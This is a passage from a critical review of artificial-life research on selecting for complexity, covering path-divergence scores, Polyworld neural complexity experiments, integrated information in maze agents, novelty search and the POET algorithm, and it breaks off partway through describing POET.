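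File size also depends on the size and duration of the simulation. Michel and colleagues reran 40 worlds at six grid sizes and seven durations, for a total of 1,680 simulations. Total file size grew with both, but file size per cell and step generally fell. Someone maximising total file size could therefore succeed just by running a larger world for longer.

They searched for worlds that differed from one another on seven measures, including file size, rather than maximising it. The worlds they judged most interesting by eye were balanced across several measures, with no extreme value on any one.

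### Multi-Scale Path Divergence

A more recent measure, meant to exclude noise, builds on one for still pictures from *Multi-scale structural complexity of natural patterns* (2020). That paper criticizes most definitions of complexity for leaving researchers to decide subjectively what is structure and what is noise. Its measure blurs a picture in steps and adds up how much each step changes it. A scale contributes nothing if blurring away its details leaves the picture the same, as *Multi-scale structural complexity as a quantitative measure of visual complexity* (2024) explains. A blank picture scores zero and static scores close to zero. The measure also tracks people's judgments of visual complexity, but only after researchers remove the finest and coarsest scales, which brings back some subjective choice.

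Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, apply the same idea to movement over time. For a simulation made of particles, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Divide the run into time windows, and in each window record how far and in which direction each particle moves over a fixed interval. This gives every particle its own distribution of moves.
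2. Measure how different these distributions are for each pair of particles and take the average, after subtracting the difference that sampling error alone would produce. If a fraction p of the particles move in one way and the rest in another, and the distance between the two ways is D, the average is 2p(1 − p)D. With D = 1, an even split gives 0.5 and a split of nine to one gives 0.18.
3. List the averages for successive windows as a series.
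4. Smooth the series by averaging neighbouring windows in pairs, then in fours, and so on. At each stage, divide the squared change by the squared size of the series before smoothing. The score is the average of these ratios.

If all the particles move alike, every number in the series is zero, and so is the score. This is true of a still world, a single drifting blob and, apart from sampling error, particles that all jitter at random. If the particles move differently from one another, but always in the same way, the series might be 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4. Smoothing leaves it unchanged, so the score is again zero. The series 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 changes only at the last stage of smoothing, when 0 and 4 both become 2, and scores 0.17.

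The highest possible score is 0.5, because averaging two non-negative numbers removes at most half of their sum of squares. The series 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 reaches it because each stage of smoothing halves its only burst. A world in which all the particles behave alike except for one brief episode would therefore score highest, though most people would not call it complex.

Akhtyrchenko and colleagues tested the measure on artificial cases with known answers. Particles that split from one blob into groups with different motions scored highest, and two groups that kept their own fixed speeds scored low. The measure also gave a low score when all the particles changed speed at once, although this was clearly a change in the system.

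They then searched for high scores in three kinds of simulated world. The first was the family of cellular automata in which, as in the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends only on its current state and its number of live neighbours. The second was Flow-Lenia, where they tracked specks carried along by the matter. The third was Particle Life++, in which 600 particles attract or repel one another according to a small neural network. In each world, they compared the highest-scoring candidates with random ones from the same search space.

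| World | What the search covered | Winners against random controls |
|---|---|---|
| Life-like cellular automata | All 262,144 rules | The top rule scored clearly higher than 32 random rules |
| Flow-Lenia | 110 parameters, in ten separate runs | Higher in 9 of 10 runs |
| Particle Life++ | The network's weights, in seven separate runs | Higher in 7 of 7 runs |

The comparison of cellular automata used new starting grids, so the top rule's advantage is not specific to the grids used to select it. The Game of Life will not necessarily score well, because the score depends on what a rule does from typical random starts, and the Game of Life's most elaborate patterns require carefully arranged starting grids.

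The Flow-Lenia result is weaker than it looks. In each run, the search tried 800 candidates on the same four simulations, each with its own fixed starting state and random numbers. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues then replayed the best candidate and three random ones on those same four simulations. The best of 800 would usually outscore the random ones there even if its score were mostly luck. Luck could matter a lot, because they also found that changing only the random numbers could alter a simulation as much as changing its rule. They accept that the result does not show the winners would do well from new starting states.

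The typical advantage in Flow-Lenia was also small, at about 0.0005. A series that varied randomly by about 5% around a steady level would score roughly the same.

In Particle Life++, most random networks settle into a state in which almost nothing moves. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues had to add a reward for average differences between particles to get the search out of that state. The controls were therefore easy to beat, and much of the gain may come from movement itself.

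They also tested whether the measure captures anything beyond its own formula by restarting Flow-Lenia worlds from saved moments with different random numbers and comparing the results. In all ten runs, the futures diverged more when the particles' movements had differed more at the moment of restarting. This is good evidence that the second step of the calculation detects moments when a world could develop in several ways, but it doesn't validate the final score, which depends on how the differences change over time.

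The most ambitious claim concerns frustration, a term from physics for competing interactions that stop a system from settling into one best arrangement. Some physicists think it underlies the complexity of life. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues temporarily divided Flow-Lenia worlds into nine walled compartments, removed the walls, and measured how far the later history departed from that of an undivided copy. Worlds with high scores departed more than random ones in 8 of 10 runs after 5,000 steps. But the researchers had chosen 20,000 steps in advance as the decisive test, and the count at that point was 7 of 10. Chance would produce a count at least that high about 17% of the time. A similar test in Particle Life++ gave 6 of 7. The researchers call the evidence underpowered in their discussion of limitations, which seems fairer than their abstract's statement that they establish the claim.

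They present their formula as an alternative to searches that use a neural network, such as a vision-language model, to judge what is interesting. Their early attempts to compare the two approaches were inconclusive.

### Patterns with nothing to do

All of these scores are computed from a record of what happened, such as a final image, a film or a list of movements. A recording of a pattern would score the same as the pattern itself, so the scores cannot detect whether anything in the simulation senses its surroundings and responds to them. A glider that persists for a thousand steps has not solved a problem, because it was given no problem to solve. We therefore cannot learn from these experiments whether selecting for complexity produces intelligence, however well the searches work. To connect complexity and intelligence, Adachi and colleagues suggest selecting for an ability such as movement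 and watching what happens to complexity.

Michel and colleagues came closest to setting a task. They put all the matter in one corner of a walled grid with narrow passages and searched for worlds in which it ended up in as many different places as possible. In some of these worlds, a large pattern broke into smaller, faster pieces that could get through the passages. The search scored each world only by the final position of the matter's centre of mass, not by complexity.

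## Selecting simulated brains for complexity, for a task or for survival

Unlike a glider, a simulated animal can succeed or fail at something. Researchers who evolve agents with neural networks can therefore measure the complexity of an agent's network separately from the agent's success and check whether the two go together. They have chosen the parents of each new generation by the complexity of their networks or by their score on a task, or have simply let the agents survive and reproduce.

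### A robot arm evolved for complexity

In 2006 Olaf Sporns, one of the inventors of the neural complexity measure, and Max Lungarella evolved a simulated robot arm next to a block that moved at random. They selected arms for grasping the block in some runs and for complexity alone in others. According to Yaeger, the arms selected for complexity grasped the block as efficiently as those selected for grasping.

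This is the best evidence that a search for complexity can produce a useful skill without selecting for it. But apart from the block, the arm's world was either empty or filled with random noise.

### Polyworld

Yaeger built Polyworld to explore whether open-ended evolution could produce intelligent agents. Its agents live on a flat plane with food and walls. Each agent sees a row of coloured pixels from its own position, and its neural network controls seven actions: move, turn, eat, mate, attack, light and focus. The genome sets the number of groups of neurons, their sizes, how densely they connect and how fast the connections change with experience. Agents spend energy by acting, and regain it by eating food or killing and eating other agents. Two agents reproduce if they are in the same place and both try to mate.

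In the complexity experiments, the world held 90 to 300 agents. About 80% of the food grew at one end and 20% at the other, with two barriers in between. A network could have up to 217 neurons and 45,584 connections. Polyworld normally deducts energy from agents for every neuron and connection, but Yaeger turned this off to simplify the analysis, so agents lost no energy for having bigger brains.

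Every run started with identical agents whose networks were close to the smallest possible. They tended to move towards green, the colour of food, and away from red, the colour of attacking agents. This behaviour was not enough to survive on, and in test runs such a population died out unless it evolved.

The program recorded the activity of every neuron at every step. When an agent died, Yaeger calculated its neural complexity with the simplified formula, leaving out the neurons that receive the visual input.

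### Natural selection against random drift

Complexity was almost certain to rise from such a simple start, whether or not selection favoured it. In *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2008) separated selection from drift by running every simulation twice.

The first run is normal, and the program records every birth and death. The second starts from the same population. Whenever an agent died in the first run, the program kills a random agent at the same time in the second. Whenever two agents had offspring, it breeds two random agents and puts their offspring in a random place. Agents in the second run still see and move, but nothing they do affects whether they live or reproduce. The method resembles the shadow runs in tests of evolutionary activity, except that the second run simulates whole agents with working brains.

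The match is not perfect. The mutation rate is part of the genome, so it can evolve differently in the two runs, and agents that move differently see different things. Yaeger and colleagues expected neither difference to matter much.

They made ten such pairs of runs, each lasting 30,000 steps, or about 400 generations. During roughly the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose significantly faster under natural selection than under drift. It then levelled off under selection but kept rising under drift. Complexity under drift caught up at about step 7,000, and from about step 8,000 to the end its average was significantly higher. The averages were about 0.275 under selection and 0.33 under drift.

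Yaeger's explanation is that the agents had found a good enough way of living. By about step 4,000, most of them lived in the two food patches, with about four times as many in the rich patch as in the poor one, roughly in proportion to the food. Biologists expect this distribution of animals that forage efficiently, and it changed little after step 7,000. An agent in this world could do well by staying in a patch and trying often to eat and mate. Most further mutations would have made it worse at this, so selection removed them and held complexity roughly steady.

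In three of the ten runs, complexity rose again after step 20,000, to about the level reached under drift. Yaeger and colleagues think a better way of living had appeared and spread. With more time, complexity might have risen again in more of the ten runs.

Drift also levelled off, at about step 10,000, but for a different reason. The genome has a fixed length, and by then about half its bits were on and half off, so further mutations only shuffled them.

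These results partly support both sides of the argument over the fossil record. Selection increased complexity, but only while the agents needed better brains to survive. Yaeger and colleagues add that selection would reduce complexity where its drawbacks outweighed its benefits, as when cave animals lose their eyes. They expect complexity to increase further in worlds with more varied ways of living, but these experiments used only one simple world.

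Agents in the drift runs ended with more complex brains than the agents under selection, yet they never gathered at the food. Without selection for competence, their greater neural complexity did not make them more competent.

### Complexity as the fitness function in Polyworld

Yaeger then replaced natural selection with selection for neural complexity. The program kept a ranked list of the most neurally complex agents that had ever lived, usually 30 of them. Whenever an agent died, the program bred a replacement from two agents on the list. To check that the method worked, Yaeger first used it to select for slowness, and the whole population evolved to stay almost still.

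With complexity as the score, average complexity reached about 0.9, roughly three times the level in the other runs. After about 6,000 steps, when average complexity was around 0.75, most agents turned in tight circles and ignored food and one another. Near the peak, their behaviour became more varied, although some still circled. Even then, they didn't seek out food, and Yaeger saw no sign that they sought out mates.

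Circling gets a high score because the simplified formula is high when signals are both varied and related to one another. As the agent circles, the scene keeps changing, which gives its network a lot of entropy. But neighbouring pixels tend to show the same object, and each view overlaps with the one before, so the signals are also related.

| How the program chose parents | Average neural complexity late in the run | Behaviour |
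|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | About 0.275 | Gathered at the food in efficient proportions |
| At random | About 0.33 | Never gathered at the food |
| By neural complexity | About 0.9 | Mostly circled, later did more varied things, but did not seek food |

The last row rests on much less evidence than the other two. Yaeger made only a few runs with complexity as the score and plotted one of them, whereas the comparison with drift used ten pairs of runs. Yaeger and colleagues say that selecting purely for complexity "consistently" produced spinning, but don't say how many runs they made. The gap in complexity scores is so large that it is unlikely to be a fluke, but one plotted run is weak evidence for claims about what such agents would never learn to do.

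These agents also had no need to forage, because the program bred them for complexity regardless of how well they ate. The experiment therefore tested whether foraging would appear as a by-product of complex brains, as grasping had in the arm.

### When complexity and useful behaviour coincide

Yaeger attributes the difference between the arm and Polyworld to what each environment offered. The arm could raise its complexity score only by giving its network signals that were not random, and only the block provided them, since empty space produced no signal and noise had no structure. The arm therefore had to attend to the block to score highly, and this led to grasping.

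Polyworld has many other sources of varied, structured signals. Food appears and disappears, barriers block the way, and other agents move under the control of their own networks. Most of an agent's seven actions also change what it experiences. Most ways of getting such signals have nothing to do with food, and turning on the spot is one of the easiest.

On this account, selecting for complexity produces a useful behaviour when that behaviour is the easiest way to get rich signals. If there were a slowly turning lamp beside the block, the arm might evolve to follow the lamp and leave the block alone.

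The explanation is plausible, and Yaeger calls it almost certain, but these experiments don't test it. The arm and the Polyworld agents differ in their bodies and their range of actions as well as in their surroundings. A direct test would add other moving objects to the arm's world, or remove everything interesting from Polyworld except food.

Related work on robots supports the idea that movement can account for much of a network's complexity. In *Mapping Information Flow in Sensorimotor Networks*, Lungarella and Sporns (2006) argue that information processing depends on an animal's body and movements as well as its nervous system, because body and movement affect the signals the nervous system receives. A search can therefore raise a network's complexity by changing where the agent looks, without making the network any better at using what it sees.

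Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009) report a success like the arm's, using predictive information, the amount that an agent's present sensor readings reveal about its next ones. A sensor that never changes scores 0 bits, as does one that flickers at random. A sensor that strictly alternates between on and off scores 1 bit. They physically joined robots into chains, with a separate controller for each robot and no communication between robots. When each controller learned to maximise predictive information for its own wheels, the chain's movement became more coordinated.

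The joints presumably explain much of this. A segment that pulls against its neighbours gets jerked about unpredictably, while one that moves with them can predict what its sensors will register. As with the block, the physical set-up made the high-scoring behaviour useful.

This weakens the hope that a complexity score would spare the designer from choosing a task. Sporns and Lungarella gave no reward for grasping, but they put a graspable block in an otherwise uninteresting world. A designer who wanted intelligence would need to know a good deal about it to build a world in which intelligent behaviour was the easiest source of complexity.

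### Networks with no world at all

Varley and Bongard (2024), in *Evolving higher-order synergies reveals a trade-off between stability and information integration capacity*, evolved networks that had no environment. Each network was a ring of twelve on-off nodes. A node's next state depended on its own state and those of its four nearest neighbours, according to a table specific to that node. Evolution could change these tables.

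They evolved separate populations for redundancy, for synergy, and for neural complexity in its original form. Information is redundant when several nodes each carry it, as with three copies of one coin flip. It is synergistic when only the combination of nodes carries it, as when a third bit is the exclusive-or of two others. The O-information covers both in one measure, which is the sum of the nodes' separate entropies, minus the entropy of the whole, minus the simplified neural complexity. For the three copies this gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 bit, and for the exclusive-or it gives 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 bit. A positive value means mostly redundancy, and a negative value means mostly synergy.

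To score a network, Varley and Bongard ran it for one step from each of its 4,096 possible states and calculated the measure from the resulting mix of states. They discarded the lower-scoring half of the population in each of 750 generations, then studied the hundred best networks of each kind.

Networks with high synergy were chaotic, so flipping a node or two tended to change many others a step later. They also had a high capacity to integrate information, meaning that the whole network predicted its next state much better than its halves did separately. Networks with high redundancy were extremely stable and integrated almost no information. Networks evolved for neural complexity fell between the two, as they were more stable than random or synergistic networks and integrated more information than redundant ones.

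Varley and Bongard suggest that there may be a fundamental trade-off between stability and integration, which certain kinds of complexity naturally balance. If so, that favours neural complexity over synergy as an objective, since an agent needs to respond to its surroundings without losing control at every disturbance. But these very small networks have no senses and nothing to act on, so the experiment cannot show whether the balance helps an agent act.

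The effect also depends on the measure. *Information-Based Evolution of Boolean Networks*, a conference abstract, reports on similar networks that evolved under scores such as mutual information, the amount that one part of a system reveals about another. It found that they settled into fewer and shorter repeating cycles than networks that had drifted or were random, so selecting for information had made their long-term behaviour simpler.

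In a follow-up, *From description to design*, Varley and Bongard (2026) replaced evolution with gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the score and adjusts all the parameters accordingly. They used it to adjust the natural rhythms of 100 coupled oscillators and the strengths of the connections between them. One of their targets was the dual total correlation, which is another name for the simplified neural complexity.

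The method reliably raised the target statistic from 100 random starting points. In the best system for dual total correlation, most connections had weakened and a few had grown much stronger. Varley and Bongard say that structure clearly emerged, but not of a kind that an engineer could easily have designed. When they disturbed the finished systems, the gains in metastability, a measure of how much the oscillators' synchrony varies over time, were the most fragile, but even these systems averaged about twice their starting value.

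This makes complex networks much easier to produce, but the system and the statistic must both be smooth enough to compute gradients, and some simulated worlds are not. The oscillators again have no task, so someone would have to connect them to a body to learn whether their complexity is useful.

### Integrated information in a maze

Most researchers who evolve agents select for a task and then look at what happens to complexity. Edlund and colleagues did this with integrated information, which measures how far a network does more than its parts do separately. For a given way of dividing the network into parts, they calculate

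Σ H(part now | part one step later) − H(whole now | whole one step later).

Each H is the uncertainty that remains about the present state once the next state is known.

Suppose a network has two binary nodes and all four states are equally likely. If each node keeps its own state, its next state determines its present one, so the sum is 0. The whole network leaves no uncertainty either, so the result is 0 − 0 = 0 bits. If the nodes instead swap states at every step, a node's next state is independent of its present one, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty for each node. The whole network still leaves none, because anyone who sees both nodes can undo the swap, so the result is 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

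Larger networks can be divided in many ways, and integrated information is calculated for the division that loses the least information, after an adjustment for the sizes of the parts. If one node is disconnected, cutting it off loses nothing, so the whole network scores 0. Edlund and colleagues therefore also looked for the highest-scoring group of nodes within the network, which they call the main complex.

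The calculation quickly becomes impossible as the number of nodes grows. Seven nodes can be divided in 877 ways and ten in 115,975. The 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* can be divided in about 5 × 10⁴⁵⁷ ways.

Their agents had twelve binary elements: six sensors, two motors and four internal nodes. Each agent had to get as far as it could through a series of walls, each with one door at a random position. While the agent stood in a doorway, a sensor showed whether the next door was to the right. The signal stopped when the agent left the doorway, so the agent had to remember the direction until it reached the next wall.

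Edlund and colleagues ran this 64 times, each time with 300 genomes for 50,000 generations. In the most successful run, the agents evolved a one-bit memory for the direction at around generation 15,000, and the measures of complexity rose at the same time. The final agent reached 88% of the maximum score. A hand-written controller reached only 93%, because the experiment made every controller act slightly at random. They tested agents on ten new mazes, so the score did not simply reflect a memorised route.

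Across the 64 runs, the integrated information of the main complex had a rank correlation of 0.94 with final fitness, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The other five measures had correlations between 0.34 and 0.78.

That is a strong relationship, but selection acted only on progress through the maze, and integrated information, the measure of complexity, rose as a result. The runs also fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the agents could use the doorway signal, and this difference may account for much of the correlation. Even the agents that did well on new mazes had faced only one kind of problem.

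Edlund and colleagues use dreaming as an example of how a brain could be complex without producing behaviour. A dreaming brain has no predictive information because its sensors and motors are idle, but its integrated information could still be high.

Results from living neurons are similarly mixed. *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) reports on cultures of cortical cells that repeatedly received signals generated by hidden sources and gradually came to respond selectively to particular sources. The paper concludes that integrated information varied with a model-based estimate of how much the network was revising its beliefs about the sources, and did not directly reflect how well the network performed.

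### Complexity as a by-product of size

Complexity can rise with fitness without contributing to it. Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025) tested this in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, using a control similar to Yaeger's drift runs.

Their agents had to find food on a small grid and avoid poison, using colour to tell them apart. The colours that meant food changed up to three times during an agent's 100-step trial. Each agent first practised for 1,000 trials, adjusting its connections by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to reward. Evolution then changed the networks' layout and starting weights over 400 generations of 150 agents.

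The original neural complexity takes too long to compute for large networks, so Heesom-Green and colleagues used a simpler measure. They scored how far a network divides into modules and how short the paths between its nodes are, both from 0 to 1, and divided the smaller score by the larger. A network with 0.3 for modules and 0.6 for paths gets 0.5. The ratio is a crude measure of balance, since a network with 0.1 for both would get the highest possible score, 1.

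When larger networks used no extra energy, networks grew over the generations and scored higher on this measure, in both stable and changing environments. When larger networks used more energy, the evolved networks were smaller, and in three of the four environments they scored significantly lower for structure. The agents found food just as well, though 20 runs per condition may have been too few to detect a small difference. More seasons led to smaller networks, probably because the agents ate less and did not get enough energy to support larger ones.

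Heesom-Green and colleagues then ran evolution with random fitness scores, so the task had no influence. Networks of a given size mostly had the same range of structural complexity as before. The researchers concluded that structural complexity had probably risen because the networks grew, and that they could not single it out as a cause of good performance.

They suspect that this is partly because their networks had no memory. That would help reconcile the result with that of Edlund and colleagues, whose agents needed memory and evolved it in the best runs. When a task requires an agent to combine what it sees with what it remembers, integrated information may rise because it helps with the task. On other tasks, it may rise only incidentally.

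### Complexity as an addition to a task score

Rewarding complexity may still help a search that also rewards task performance. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, reasoned that a mutation can improve a brain in some general way before it improves performance. Selection on the task alone does not favor such a mutation, so it may disappear by chance. If selection also rewarded the general improvement, the mutation would persist until later mutations could build on it.

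They multiplied each agent's task score by a bonus:

fitness = 1.1^α × (κ/κ_max + 1),

where α is performance on the task, κ is some measure of the brain and κ_max is its highest possible value. The bonus lies between 1 and 2. In their main task α is the number of trials an agent gets right out of 80, and each extra success multiplies fitness by 1.1, so even a perfect brain measure is worth only about seven successes.

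In that task, blocks fall diagonally towards the agent, which has to catch small ones and avoid large ones. It sees them through four sensors and needs memory to work out where they will land. In earlier work, only about 10% of populations found a perfect solution, while most of the rest stopped at around 80% of the maximum.

Schossau and colleagues tried eight measures, with 128 runs of 10,000 generations for each. Five of them improved average performance:

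- genome length, as a stand-in for the largest brain the genome could build;
- sparseness, the share of possible connections that are missing;
- the longest of the shortest paths between nodes;
- a simplified form of integrated information;
- the information that the brain's internal states hold about the world beyond what the sensors currently show.

Rewarding genome length or sparseness helped most. Neither is complexity in the sense the proposal needs, since a longer genome amounts to room to grow and sparseness to pruning. Rewarding dense connections made agents worse at catching blocks. Rewarding either of two versions of predictive information also hindered evolution, probably because they favour agents that react directly to their sensors over agents that use memory.

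The agents' other task was to produce a sequence of zeros and ones that was as hard to compress as possible, without any source of randomness. Density helped and sparseness hurt, the reverse of the result for the block task. Genome length and integrated information helped again. Choosing a measure to add therefore requires knowing something about the task in advance, although integrated information seems a fairly safe choice.

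Schossau and colleagues also selected for each measure alone, without the task. None of the measures substantially improved performance on the sequence task. Only integrated information had a detectable effect, and it was very small. They suggest that a brain has to keep information flowing to score above zero on integrated information, which by itself makes its output somewhat less regular. Even this effect was on a task scored by compressed length, the kind of complexity score that noise maximises.

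Rewarding complexity helped most here as a modest bonus for agents already being selected for something else. The technique is useful, but it requires a task.

### Survival with room to grow

Polyworld's plateau under natural selection might have resulted from its fixed-length genome and simple world. Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, looked for ways past such a plateau in Genesis, a system where 512 agents live on a grid of simulated chemicals. Each agent senses its own energy and the chemicals around it, and can move, secrete a chemical or do nothing.

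Genesis has no performance score, but it rejects offspring whose genomes would use too much energy to run, and keeps adjusting the limit so that between 70% and 90% of agents remain viable. It also thins out lineages that become too dominant, and brings back old genomes when novelty falls too low. When Sharma gradually removed an earlier energy-based score, 7 of 12 runs kept evolving. Without either of these two mechanisms, more than 90% of runs failed. In every successful run, a compression-based measure of the agents' behaviour stopped rising at about the same level.

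Sharma first suspected that the agents needed to be able to change their surroundings. In a test with 20 runs, half the populations could secrete a chemical that others could detect. The other half used the same energy to secrete, but the program released no chemical. Complexity grew in neither group.

Changing the genome worked better. The new genome describes a small network that generates the agent's controller, and mutations can add nodes to it. The program also groups similar agents into species, which protects new designs from immediate competition with established ones. When environments changed along with the agents, networks grew from about 52 nodes to 467 over 5,000 generations. The larger networks' actions were about four times as varied, measured by entropy, and their energy efficiency was 1.21, compared with 1.02 for the small ones. In a run where Sharma capped networks at 52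 nodes, progress stopped at generation 1,200.

Sharma argues that the extra nodes were useful because performance collapsed when 90% of the connections were gone. But performance held steady until 80% were gone, which suggests that many of the connections were unnecessary. Sharma also describes the species mechanism as sharing out fitness, but doesn't explain what counts as fitness in a system that has none.

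The tests on the 467-node network all come from a single random seed, so the network might grow differently in another run. They also measure efficiency and variety of action inside Genesis, where an agent can only move, secrete or wait.

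## Search for novelty and for new challenges

Rewarding complexity directly seldom made simulated agents more competent. Other researchers dropped the complexity score and instead either rewarded any new behaviour or kept inventing harder problems for their agents, hoping that complexity would rise as a side effect.

### Rewarding whatever is new

Novelty search is evolution that rewards behaviour unlike anything seen before, whatever it achieves. The algorithm that Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe differs from an ordinary evolutionary search only in how it scores the candidates:

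1. Run each candidate and sum up what it did in a few numbers, called its behaviour descriptor. For a robot in a maze, this might be the place where it stopped.
2. Compare the descriptor with those of the current population and with an archive of behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared.
3. Score the candidate by its average distance from its k nearest neighbours among them.
4. Let the highest scorers reproduce, and add any behaviour that scores above a threshold to the archive.

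In symbols, the score is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), with i running from 1 to k,

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest behaviour to x. Suppose earlier robots stopped 1, 2, 3 and 10 metres along a corridor, k is 2, and distance means the squared gap, as in Lehman and Stanley's experiments. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres has its nearest neighbours at 2 and 3 metres and scores 0.25. One that stops at 7 metres has its nearest neighbours at 10 and 3 metres and scores (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5. It is much more likely to have offspring, although nobody has decided that 7 metres is a good place to be.

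Without an archive, the search could abandon a behaviour and later earn a reward for rediscovering it. According to *BR-NS* (2021), this can also happen in behaviour spaces with many dimensions if the archive is too small.

Lehman and Stanley expect complexity to rise because simple behaviours eventually run out. Once a two-legged robot has fallen over in all the easy ways, it can do something new only by staying up a little longer, and eventually by walking. They combine novelty search with NEAT, which starts with very small neural networks and occasionally adds units or connections, so simple behaviours tend to come first.

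They tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to find its way through a maze. The robot had six sensors for nearby walls and four that showed the direction of the goal. The ordinary score rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, but the mazes had dead ends that led near it. Novelty search used only the robot's final position as its descriptor. In a third set of runs, the program chose parents at random. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots.

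| How the program chose parents | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the finishing place | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| At random | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

A later passage in the same paper reports four successes, not three, for the search that rewarded closeness to the goal, but this doesn't change the conclusion. In the medium maze, novelty search tested about 18,000 robots on average to find a solution, while rewarding closeness took about 56,000.

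Lehman and Stanley then evolved controllers for a two-legged robot, describing each controller by the position of the robot's centre of mass once per second. Over 50 runs, the best walker from each run covered 4.0 metres on average under novelty search and 2.9 metres when the program rewarded distance walked. The best walker from any run covered 13.7 metres with novelty search, compared with 6.8 metres with the distance reward.

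The evidence that complexity rises is weaker. The networks that solved the medium maze had 25 connections on average under novelty search and 67 under a score for closeness to the goal. The best walkers had 88 connections with novelty search and 273 without it. Lehman and Stanley interpret this as a sign that novelty search moves towards complexity more efficiently. It seems at least as natural to conclude that novelty search found simpler solutions. Either way, the sizes of finished networks don't show whether behaviour keeps becoming more complex during a run.

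### Why ambitious objectives can mislead

Lehman and Stanley argue that a score for closeness to a goal doesn't reward the intermediate steps, or "stepping stones", unless they happen to resemble the goal. To escape a woven finger trap, for example, a person has to push their fingers together, which seems to make matters worse. A search that rewarded only pulling them apart would never find the way out. The more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to know the intermediate steps in advance, and the more likely the score is to lead the search into a dead end.

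In a slide presentation, Stanley describes a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people breed images by picking the ones they like. The images that led to the skull did not look like one, and people had chosen them because they were interesting for other reasons. A computer search that rewarded resemblance to the finished picture still did badly after 30,000 generations. Stanley argues that a more accurate measure of resemblance would only make the results worse.

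In Avida, one population reached the hardest logic function through a harmful mutation, which gives the argument some independent support. The argument also counts against using a complexity score as the objective. If the precursors of a complex thing are not especially complex themselves, a search that maximises complexity will discard them.

It is less clear how far the argument generalises. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, suggest that pursuing fixed objectives may limit what machine learning as a whole can achieve. But they designed the mazes to be deceptive and warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is simply better. In the medium maze, rewarding closeness to the goal was slow but clearly better than random choice.

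Novelty search also succeeds less often as the maze gets harder. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), it solved the medium maze 49 times and the hard one 48 times, but a very hard maze only 39 times and an extremely hard one 24 times.

Large language models show that training on a fixed objective can produce many abilities that nobody scored separately. Their developers train them mainly to predict the next piece of text. That objective doesn't measure closeness to intelligence, though, so it isn't quite the kind that Lehman and Stanley criticise.

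### Worthless variety and hidden goals

One objection to novelty search is that most new behaviour is worthless. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could wander off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in 2. Robots no longer had to learn to steer around walls to reach somewhere new, because they could drift away in a slightly different direction.

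A robot in a closed maze can keep finishing in new places if one measures its position finely enough. Lehman and Stanley concede that a robot that keeps stopping in slightly different spots would interest no one, like the wandering paths in Hintze's model. They leave the difference between complexity and interesting complexity to future research.

Novelty search can work even when the space of behaviours is large. When Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times during a run instead of once at the end, novelty search solved the closed hard maze about as quickly. They think this is because NEAT starts with small networks, which can't easily produce erratic behaviour.

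The behaviour descriptor may also reintroduce the goal, since in the maze both are places. Lehman and Stanley varied the descriptor to see how much this matters. When it recorded only the robot's distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, because it treated robots in quite different parts of the maze as the same. When it recorded only which square of a grid the robot had stopped in, nearly every run succeeded, even with just four squares.

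Lehman and Stanley advise leaving aspects of behaviour that are unrelated to the objective out of the behaviour descriptor. This is good advice, but only someone who has an objective can follow it. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) also notes that the design of the descriptor directly affects how well the search works. The designer of a novelty search therefore still has to know which differences in behaviour matter, even without knowing how to reach the goal.

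One way to reduce worthless variety is to set a minimal criterion, a basic condition that every candidate must meet before it can reproduce. In the open maze, for example, candidates might have to stay inside the original boundary. Lehman and Stanley compare this to nature, where an organism can live in almost any way as long as it reproduces.

A minimal criterion has to be easy enough for some candidates to meet from the start, so it puts no pressure on them to improve once they meet it. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) makes this criticism of an earlier method in which problems and solvers evolve together under minimal criteria alone. That method also rejects any new problem that no current solver can solve, so problems can become harder only by drift.

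Another approach, called quality diversity, keeps the best candidate of each kind. A program might sort a robot's walking gaits by how much they use each leg and keep the fastest in each group. If the robot then damaged a leg, it could switch to the fastest gait that hardly used that leg. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) credit such methods with rapid recovery from damage in robots and with solving Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that earlier programs had failed at. They attribute much of this success to "goal-switching", in which a copy of a solution to one problem replaces the current solution to another problem where it looks promising.

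Quality diversity deals with worthless variety by reintroducing a performance score within each group, but someone still has to define the groups. Wang and colleagues point out that it also does not keep inventing new problems.

### POET and its obstacle courses

POET invents the problems as well as the solutions. Its designers, who include Lehman, Stanley and Clune, applied it to a simulated two-legged walker on obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. Each course has its own agent, a neural network that controls the walker. POET starts with one flat course and an untrained agent, then repeats four steps:

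1. **Create.** It makes random changes to courses whose agents already do well, for instance by widening the gaps.
2. **Filter.** It tries out an agent on each new course and discards the course if the agent scores below 50, which means it is too hard, or above 300, which means it is too easy. It gives priority to the courses least like earlier ones.
3. **Train.** It improves each agent on its own course by testing 512 random variations of the network and shifting the weights towards the ones that scored well.
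4. **Transfer.** At intervals, it tests agents on one another's courses. If a visiting agent does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

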